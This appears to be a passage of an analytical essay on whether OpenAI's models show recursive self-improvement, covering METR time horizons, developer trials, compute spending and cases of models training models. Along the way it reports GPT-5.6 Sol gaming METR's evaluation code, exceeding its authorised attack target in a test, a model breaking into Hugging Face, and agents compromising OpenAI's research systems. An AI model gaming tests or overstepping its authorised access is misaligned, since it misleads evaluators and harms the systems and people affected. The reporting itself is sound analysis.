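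METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because the exclusion left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

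Simplifying the earlier example shows why the choice can matter so much. The agent with a four-hour horizon succeeded on 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks. Suppose it also cheated on many of the sixteen-hour tasks, and counting those attempts as successes raises its success rate on them to 73%. METR's curve uses the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, the agent's success rate now falls from 2 at one hour to 1 at sixteen hours, a drop of one unit over four doublings of task length. The curve has to fall one more unit to reach 50%, which is 0 on this scale. That takes another four doublings and gives a horizon of 256 hours. No task in the example takes longer than 16 hours, so this result comes from extending a nearly flat line far beyond the data.

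Neither way of scoring the cheating shows whether the model could have solved the tasks within the rules. Counting it as failure is fairer for a customer who needs working software, because an agent that finds the answer key has not written the program. But for someone worried about what the model might be able to do, the resulting 11.3 hours could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

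A similar problem had arisen with GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives an estimate of 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours when cheating counts. Counting cheating roughly doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4 but multiplied the one for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20.

METR also looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result. On the standard scoring, the model had about the same horizon as Claude Opus 4.6, released almost five months earlier. So when Altman announced the singularity, the best-known outside measure of coding ability could not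 show whether OpenAI's newest model was a large advance or no advance at all.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the updated results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The new figure fits the earlier ones fairly well, since going from o3's two hours in April 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 takes a little over four doublings in 17 months, or one about every four months.

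Progress on these tasks has therefore been faster since 2025 than before that, when each doubling took about seven months. The measurements don't identify the cause, and larger training budgets could shorten the doubling time even if agents contributed nothing to the research.

OpenAI also reports progress on misbehaviour. According to its launch page, in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised attack target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test, which covers a narrower kind of rule-breaking than METR's definition of cheating.

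### Trials with working programmers

A long time horizon does not mean that programmers get more done. METR measured productivity separately in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

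Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Their mistake is a good reason to doubt self-reported gains, including the two- or threefold increase that Altman cited in "The Gentle Singularity".

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. AI had probably gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, but neither result ruled out a slowdown.

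The later trial probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If agents help most with those tasks, the trial left out the largest savings. METR considered the data too unreliable for a firm estimate and began redesigning the experiment. Agents had become so popular that it was hard to find people willing to work without them. This suggests that developers value agents, but given the first trial's results, it is weak evidence that agents save time.

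Both trials also used older tools than those Altman had in mind in July 2026, so they do not measure how much GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra speeds up a programmer. The gain from these newer models could well be much larger.

Trials and benchmarks also differ for more lasting reasons. METR's human testers start out knowing little about the software, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who has maintained the program for years. Real projects have standards that tests don't cover. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half the changes that had passed SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

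The work that isn't coding also limits the productivity gain. If writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's week and an agent makes that part five times faster, the week's work still takes 68% as long as before, because the other 60% hasn't changed. The engineer becomes about one and a half times as productive. Reviewing the agent's code would reduce the gain further.

The gap was still there in late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's published data on tasks its employees gave to agents. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks. He added that the real horizon grew far more slowly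 between June and October than extrapolations of the chart would predict.

Naam's ratio is approximate because his METR-based figures are estimated from a general index of ability, not measured directly on the same models. Critics have also pointed out that employees sometimes ask for impossible things, which would lower the success rate of even the best agent. But even if the ratio were several times smaller, a working week on METR's tasks would still be a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone on a real project.

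### From coding to research

Coding is a large part of AI research, so better agents are bound to help with some of that research. Researchers test an idea by writing a program, running it, fixing what breaks and measuring the result. METR's tasks include some machine-learning work of this kind. An agent that can do a week's worth of this work gives researchers more time and lets them try ideas that would once have taken too long to program.

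Researchers also have to choose which question to study, decide whether a surprising result is real and recognise when to give up on an approach. These decisions are harder to train for because no set of tests can mark them within seconds. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at these than at coding. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

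The main dispute is over how far skill at coding will carry over to such decisions. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, which suggests that agents may overcome a current weakness within a few years. But it has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and research is messier than most programming. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. High scores on coding benchmarks are therefore good evidence that agents can carry out more of the experiments that researchers design, but weak evidence that they can decide which experiments to run.

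## The compute buildout: what was promised, what was built and what it buys

Coding agents need chips to run on, and so do any experiments they program. Spending on computing capacity, Altman's other main ground for his claim, therefore matters for AI research as well as for OpenAI's sales. But most of the totals OpenAI has announced are plans for the end of the decade, and totals in dollars or gigawatts do not show how much of the capacity will go to research.

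### Four uses of compute

The most familiar use is the large training run, which Altman described around March 2026 in an interview transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. A researcher enters one command, and an enormous number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, start work on a single computation. After weeks or months, it produces the model's weights, which Altman called "really just a file of numbers".

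Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to run the model rather than to adjust its weights, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Long tasks take especially large amounts of compute, since one attempt may run to hundreds of steps and earn a score only at the end. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do tasks that it previously could not do however long it was allowed to run. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, it does this largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs.

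Research experiments are trial runs, usually much smaller than the run that produces a finished model. To test whether a different mix of training text would help, researchers can train two small models that differ only in the mix, then repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the advantage lasts as the models grow. They can extrapolate to larger models because ability rises in a regular way with the resources that go into a model, a relationship OpenAI described some years ago in its work on "scaling laws". Many ideas fail, so a company that can run a hundred trials at once should find the good ones sooner than one that can run ten.

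The remaining use is inference, both for customers and for the company's own staff. OpenAI sells inference by the token, and at the summit Altman's interviewer recalled often hearing him say that compute is revenue. OpenAI's researchers are also heavy users. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values their use of coding agents at the prices customers pay.

Compute used for experiments and internal agents can speed up AI research directly. Training runs and reinforcement learning can do so indirectly, by producing the model that powers the next agents. Running a model for customers, for example to draft a contract, brings in money and perhaps some useful feedback, but does no research. Most chips can switch between these uses, so a company's total capacity sets an upper limit on its research compute but does not show how much it uses for research.

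### Targets, contracts and working machines

In October 2025, Altman called OpenAI's infrastructure spending a "company scale bet" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Later that month, he said OpenAI planned about 30 gigawatts of compute at a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion, which includes running the equipment as well as buying it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He also said he eventually wanted an "AI factory" that could add a gigawatt every week.

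In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion through 2030, down from $1.4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI had halved the amount it meant to build. In April it was still telling investors that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*. $600 billion for 30 gigawatts is $20 billion per gigawatt, and Parekh puts the usual price at $50 billion or more. The difference is probably due to timing. If OpenAI rents a data centre that opens in 2029, it will have paid only a year or two of the rent by the end of 2030.

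The forecast soon rose again, to about $750 billion by September. A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal gave $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, takes the July figure from the Financial Times and warns that it covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so part of the increase may reflect a change in definition.

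Signed contracts are firmer than forecasts, but they may be less binding than their totals suggest. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small site that tracks such deals, counted $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI in mid-November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total takes every contract at face value, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never reach, and most of it has no published cancellation terms. Anthropic, which has filed documents for a share sale, has $441.7 billion in contracts that the site marks as non-cancelable.

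| Part of the plan | Early statement | Latest position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | About 30 GW for $1.4 trillion (October 2025) | 30 GW by 2030 (April 2026) | Target |
| Spending through 2030 | About $600 billion (February 2026) | About $750 billion, or $856 billion with infrastructure (July to September 2026) | Forecast |
| Pace of building | 1 GW a week (October 2025) | Still the plan in late July 2026 | Long-term aim |
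| Supply contracts | $250 billion with Microsoft (October 2025) | $730.4 billion at face value (November 2026) | Signed |
| Ohio campus | 20-year lease (August 2026) | First 0.8 GW due in 2028 | Signed, not yet running |
| Abilene, Texas | Training a new model (about March 2026) | Flagship site, with development continuing (August 2026) | Partly running |
| OpenAI's own chip | In use at scale by the end of 2026 (about March 2026) | Made, and efficient according to Altman (October 2026) | Wide use still a target in March |

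Abilene is the clearest example of capacity that OpenAI was already using when Altman spoke on *Relentless*. At the summit he said OpenAI was training a model there that he hoped would be the best in the world, and acknowledged that extreme weather had shut the site down for a while. Most of the other large numbers refer to machines that did not yet exist. For example, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that construction in Ohio, where the plan includes at least ten gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, will run through 2032.

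Dollar figures for individual sites can mislead too. On the day of Altman's remark, *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that a 3.2-gigawatt OpenAI data centre called Camellia would cost $20 billion. That is about $6 billion a gigawatt, an eighth of the cost per gigawatt implied by the $1.4 trillion plan. The price presumably leaves out the chips, which are the most expensive part.

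OpenAI first relied mainly on Stargate for its capacity, a venture of roughly half a trillion dollars with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. By August 2026 it was renting much more from outside providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and its head of data centres had left, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. Smaller suppliers have joined them, including the cloud company TensorWave, which agreed in November to provide 457 megawatts of capacity with AMD chips over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

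By renting, OpenAI gets capacity without paying for the buildings up front, but it has not given up on owning data centres. In October Altman told the podcast host John Collison that the company was learning to build its own, according to *Sam Altman: self-replicating data centres are 'within grasp'* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only. Altman said at the summit that the company wanted the cheapest and most energy-efficient inference chip, not necessarily the fastest. His reason was the demand he expected for agents. The chip could help research by making internal agents cheaper to run, but it cannot handle the large training runs.

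### The cost of a gigawatt a week

Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 gigawatts gives about $47 billion a gigawatt. At that price, adding a gigawatt every week would cost about $2.4 trillion a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A year of building at Altman's pace would cost nearly 50 times that revenue, which doesn't yet cover even OpenAI's current costs. In the third quarter the company took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

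The comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI would pay the $47 billion over the life of the equipment, not all in the first year. But spreading the payments only delays the problem. If OpenAI paid for each gigawatt evenly over five years, each year of building would add about $0.5 trillion to the annual bill. By the fifth year, it would be paying for five years' worth of data centres at once, and the bill would be back at $2.4 trillion.

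Even the $350 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2030 in the July presentation would not come close to paying for a gigawatt a week. The whole cost would have to fall below $7 billion a gigawatt, and that would leave nothing for staff or other expenses. The target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 is much more modest. Even if OpenAI started from nothing at the end of 2026, it could meet that target by adding about one gigawatt every seven weeks.

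Altman has treated a gigawatt a week as a goal to work towards as revenue and confidence in the models grow. He hopes robots will help make it affordable. Talking to Collison, he returned to the robot loop of his 2025 essay and called the resulting data centres "self-replicating". He complained that people talk much less about this than about AI doing AI research. When Collison asked whether permits and parts were the real obstacle, Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, but that it would take a long time to solve the shortage this way.

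### Power, chips and finance

At the summit, Altman said OpenAI was working in an energy-constrained world and that he was "hoping for a miracle" in the models' efficiency to allow time for building. He said turbines and transformers were both in short supply, and that making more of them required skilled workers. For the Ohio campus, SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will own it, plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion worth of transmission lines.

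Local politics may also slow construction. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, reported that just days after the American midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds. The company said it would pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). That wording would exclude a leased campus such as the one in Ohio, though OpenAI also proposed industry rules that would apply to any builder.

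Chips are scarce too. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. His *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If three times the money buys at least three times the computing power, OpenAI can keep up its pace only by taking a growing share of the world's supply. Altman told Collison, "I think the invisible hand is failing right now." High prices had not yet brought enough new memory factories, he said, because manufacturers remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many.

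How well chips can run agents depends on memory and on how fast the chips exchange data, as well as on raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The shortage may therefore limit agents less than it limits training.

Finance is probably the least secure part of the plan. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected annual revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate of about 77% a year, revenue would total roughly $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute and infrastructure alone. The company expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it generated over the period, down from the $305 billion it forecast in May. The forecast fell even though the spending plan had grown,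 and Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction.

The partners therefore carry a large part of the risk. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly make up the difference, up to $105 billion. The guarantee suggests that OpenAI's own promise was not enough for SB Energy or its lenders.

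Recent growth gives some reason for optimism. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in August, far faster than the 77% growth the plan needs. OpenAI could still meet the plan after a few flat months, but it has little room for a long pause. An Epoch AI case study published in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the leading companies, but the case was Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

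### Do rising costs count against an explosion?

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* makes the best-known financial argument against Altman's claim. It argues that ability per unit of compute should climb steeply in an intelligence explosion, whereas OpenAI's own figures show the cost of a unit of ability rising. In those figures, OpenAI's inference expenses rose fourfold during 2025 and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%.

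Neither figure measures the cost of a given level of AI ability. The inference bill can rise fourfold because each answer costs more or because customers ask for more answers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs rose from 60 to 67 cents per dollar of sales. If inference made up all of those costs, revenue must have grown about 3.6-fold while the inference bill grew fourfold, since 4 × 60/67 is about 3.6. Most of the increase in the bill therefore came with extra sales. Cost per dollar of sales rose only 12%, and customers may have been getting more or better work for each dollar.

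Measuring the price directly requires holding ability fixed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises how Epoch AI did this. Epoch's researchers took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

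In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. The cost had fallen 725-fold, whereas the average rate of 13-fold a year would have cut it about 47-fold over 18 months. Altman's favourite figure is larger still. He said at the summit that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months, from OpenAI's first reasoning model to GPT-5.4.

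The rate depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Prices fall 75-fold a year when an ability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. All these estimates contradict the claim that a unit of ability is getting more expensive.

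In a reader comment on Epoch AI's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies lose money, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. OpenAI's margins suggest that this part is small. A drop in margin from 40% to 33% would reduce what customers pay per dollar of direct costs from $1.67 to $1.49, or by about a tenth, whereas a 13-fold fall in prices is a reduction of 92%. These margins are averages for one company, which may still sell some products below cost.

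Another reader, who goes by Mira, pointed out that a benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries, checking and human approval. The cost of finished work has probably fallen more slowly than benchmark prices, for the same reason that agents' benchmark scores exaggerate how much they help working programmers.

Tom's Hardware also reports evidence against its own argument. In one test, GPT-5.6 found 23 of 26 known security flaws, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched this at a lower cost per run when given three tries. This is an example of the same ability getting cheaper. In September, the site also covered Epoch AI's findings in *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026).

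The cost objection is stronger when it concerns the newest abilities rather than fixed ones. *The Price of Progress* finds that much recent progress has needed models that cost more to run. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that gains from reinforcement learning bring a lasting expense, because a model that reasons at greater length costs more every time someone uses it. Epoch AI replies that the expense may not last, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly. Both points can be true, because the best model can get more expensive to run each year while last year's best becomes cheap.

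Expensive new models could slow an intelligence explosion without ruling it out. If a better AI researcher costs ten times as much to run but finds improvements a hundred times as valuable, self-improvement can still speed up. That depends on how much improvement a given amount of research spending buys, which neither OpenAI's inference bill nor the price of an exam answer measures.

Falling prices are not evidence that an explosion has begun, either. Epoch AI's rougher data suggest that prices have been falling at about the same rate since November 2021, long before anyone had a useful coding agent. If AI's own research were making models more efficient at an increasing rate, prices might be expected to fall faster over time. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that they have, and that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August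 2026 as a year earlier, but it relies on a single company's index. If other measures confirm the change, AI's own research might be the cause, but so might better chips or fiercer competition.

### What the spending can show

CatalystNeuro also explains why total spending keeps rising while prices fall. When something becomes cheaper, people can find so many new uses for it that they spend more on it overall, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. A clinic that would never pay 30 cents for a model to check an appointment note might have every note checked at a fraction of a cent each.

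Altman justifies the buildout in much the same way. At the summit he said that OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence". He argued that without enough compute, the company will have to turn customers away or charge prices that only rich people can pay. Contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars are better evidence that he believes this than a podcast remark is. But this is a belief about demand, and someone who thought that AI would never do useful research could sign the same contracts. Undisclosed cancellation terms and Nvidia's guarantee also make it hard to tell how much of its own money OpenAI has put at risk.

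The spending will create capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips could soon support nearly two billion agents (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is an upper limit that assumes the agents run on cheap models. Research needs the strongest models, so far fewer agents could do it, and they would need some of the same chips for their experiments. Whether a shortage of compute would then hold them back is a separate question.

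More capacity also fits the gradual reading of Altman's claim. To support the self-improvement reading, OpenAI would have to show how much compute goes to experiments and internal agents, and how much this improves its next model. Emberson's finding that researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month is closer to that evidence than any figure in gigawatts. But it measures use by what the agents would cost at customer prices, so an overnight experiment that fails can add as much to the total as one that finds a better way to train a model.

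## What AI has done in building OpenAI's own models

During 2026, OpenAI described several occasions when its models had helped build or improve one another. These accounts give a better idea of what the agents contributed than the amount spent on them does. All of the accounts come from OpenAI, mostly from product announcements, where a company has little reason to mention its agents' failures.

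### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, describing it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run for the release. These versions tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built applications to show researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Engineers also had Codex adapt the harness and trace faults that users had run into. During the launch, the model added and removed GPUs as traffic rose and fell.

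In one smaller job, a researcher chose the question and the new model did nearly everything else. The researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done each turn. The model devised simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far each task had progressed. It then applied the rules to all the session logs from the trial and wrote a report.

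OpenAI gave no figure for how much time any of this saved or how much it improved the model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, it gained less than half a percentage point. Both gains reflect all the work that went into the release, including research projects that had taken months or years.

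Futurism's *Creation Myth* mocked the claim and noted OpenAI's more modest wording, that Codex had helped to "accelerate its own development". That wording is fair, because debugging a training run is very different from designing one. But a fault in a large run can waste weeks of expensive computing, so the help may have been very valuable. Codex's help also affected the model itself, since early versions helped to train later ones.

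In April, OpenAI gave its first figure for a gain. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes how Codex sped up the software that runs the model for customers. The old software divided the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to spread the work across the chip's cores. If a chip has 100 cores and the software cuts every request into 10 chunks, ten equal requests keep all the cores busy for one round. An eleventh request adds 10 chunks that have to wait for a second round, in which 90 cores do nothing, so 10% more work takes twice as long. Cutting each of the 11 requests into 9 slightly larger chunks would fit them into a single round only 11% longer than the original one.

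The best way to divide the work therefore depends on the traffic. Codex analysed weeks of traffic records and wrote rules for dividing requests more efficiently, which made the model generate tokens over 20% faster. OpenAI describes the agents as assistants to a team of engineers. The agents sketched approaches, set up experiments and helped identify which ideas deserved more effort.

This work did not change GPT-5.5's weights. It could still help produce the next model, because reinforcement learning runs a model many times to generate attempts at tasks. If generating those attempts took 60% of the training time and became 1.2 times as fast, training would take 90% as long. But OpenAI measured the gain on customer traffic, and training may involve a different mix of requests.

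### The statement of June 2026

On 2 June, OpenAI made a broader claim in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law on the most capable models. The company said it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", and described RSI as AI development "itself accelerated by AI".

The blueprint gives no cases or data to support the statement. The February and April cases fit its definition, but so would a single speed-up that led to nothing further, which would not be a loop. The blueprint's claim therefore requires less than the term suggests, and it does not commit OpenAI to the self-improvement reading of what Altman said the following month.

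The claim also mattered to the blueprint's argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an outside commentary, calls RSI the blueprint's "spine". OpenAI wrote that RSI might become the defining problem of AI governance in the coming decade, and that policymakers had no reliable way to measure progress towards it. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to urgently develop ways to do so.

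OpenAI had something to gain from this argument, because the blueprint asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. But the blueprint also proposed that qualified outsiders periodically check companies' measurements of RSI, which would be a risky request from a company that had made up the early signs.

### Sol and Luna

The best-known case before Altman's remark came with the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Of its three models, Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI said in a video presentation that Sol had post-trained Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex after Luna's initial training. In the prompt, the researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that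 everything was running properly.

Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said in the presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close". Two days later, her colleague Jason Liu said that most of the training configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, not work out a complete recipe. Liu said this would otherwise have taken "two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks", and he still considered it "a huge deal".

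In Liu's version, the achievement is smaller but easier to assess. Sol saved about four weeks of one person's time. The work required some skill, since settings that suit a large model can fail on a small one. But the configuration Sol started with probably already included the choices that shape a model most, such as which tasks it practises and how the software scores its answers.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna scores 62.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 59.4% for GPT-5.5, and costs a fifth as much per token. Luna is much worse at finding information in very long texts, scoring 41.3% on one test against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't measure how much Sol contributed to Luna. Measuring that would require comparing Luna with a version post-trained by people from the same starting point, and OpenAI has not published results for one.

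Luna is also weaker than Sol, including on OpenAI's tests of AI research. If Luna then post-trained an even smaller model, each model would be weaker than the one that trained it. Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine than itself. Even Sol fell short of OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### Cases published after Altman's remark

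Four days after the *Relentless* interview came out, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described two more jobs that Sol had done. Altman may well have known about both jobs when he spoke, but his listeners could not have.

In the first, Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. Kernels are the programs that carry out a model's mathematical operations on a GPU, and they run constantly, so even small inefficiencies are expensive. Together with Sol's other work on kernels, the rewriting cut the cost of serving the models by 20%. OpenAI says that Sol did the rewriting autonomously, but people had already trained it to write kernels in two programming languages that OpenAI maintains, and had invested in tools for checking that the new kernels calculated correctly.

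The second job involved a small "draft" model that helps Sol to write faster. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model. The draft model cheaply guesses the next few tokens, and Sol then checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeping them up to the first one it rejects. If the draft model guesses four tokens and Sol accepts each with probability *a*, one pass produces on average

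1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴

tokens, including one that Sol supplies itself. Raising *a* from 70% to 78% increases this average from about 2.8 tokens to 3.2, or by 17%.

Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then started and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. This is the only one of these cases in which AI carried out most of a research project, from designing the experiments to producing a finished model. But the project had an unusually clear measure of success, which OpenAI's harder research questions often lack. And because Sol checks every guess the draft model makes, a better draft model makes Sol faster but no more intelligent.

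GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI said other models had played a significant role in supervising the training, a first for one of its models.

"Supervising" could mean several things. The other models might have monitored the run for technical faults, as Codex did in February, or for cheating. They might also have judged Astra's answers during reinforcement learning, which would be a much more important contribution because their judgements would have helped determine Astra's weights. The word "first" slightly suggests that OpenAI meant more than the technical monitoring it had already described, but the announcement is unclear.

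Astra is better than Sol. OpenAI's launch page lists scores of 64.6% for Astra and 22.4% for Sol on a test of scientific computing tasks. Astra's lead is much smaller on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, at 74.1% to 72.7%. The larger training run and years of human research could account for much of the improvement, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much the supervising models added.

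People also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to OpenAI's September account of its research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, so an important part of the loop was probably on hold when Altman's remark appeared on 25 July.

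### Can a model with fixed weights improve itself?

Riemer and Peter make the most technical objection to Altman's claim, and it would apply to every one of these cases. They argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter because its weights are fixed before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data chosen by people, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help generate training data and write the software around them, but they regard this as part of a process that people start.

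They are right about the weights, but the loop can still run from one model to the next. A model with fixed weights can improve the code, data or settings that produce its successor, just as an engineer can design a better computer without any change to the engineer's brain. GPT-5.3-Codex is a modest example, because each early version could have had fixed weights while it helped improve the training of a later one.

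The fact that people start the process also matters less than Riemer and Peter suggest, for the same reason that the AI doesn't need goals of its own. A researcher who types one line and one who spends a month designing an experiment have both started the process, but the first leaves much more of the work to the AI.

The objection does rest on a real limit on speed. If improvements to a model's intelligence have to wait for a new training run, each round of the loop takes weeks or months and uses chips the company could have used for other work. Fixed weights also mean that an agent doesn't retain what it learns on the job. Whatever Sol learned while adapting Luna's configuration would be lost unless a person or program recorded it where the next agent could read it or added it to the next model's training data.

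Improvements to the serving software avoid this delay. Sol's new kernels made it cheaper to run as soon as engineers installed them, with no change to its weights, and the lower cost could then let Sol spend longer looking for further savings. Each cycle of this loop might take days. The gains would tend to shrink, though, because software can only remove waste, and every chip has a maximum speed. If half of a chip's capacity is wasted, perfect software can double its output, but after that only better chips or a different model can help. The software loop could run at the same time as the slower loop through training, but only the training loop can keep making models more intelligent.

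### How much of the loop each case closes

The table arranges the cases by what the AI helped to improve, starting with the contributions that close the least of the loop.

| What improved | Case | Public before 25 July? | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
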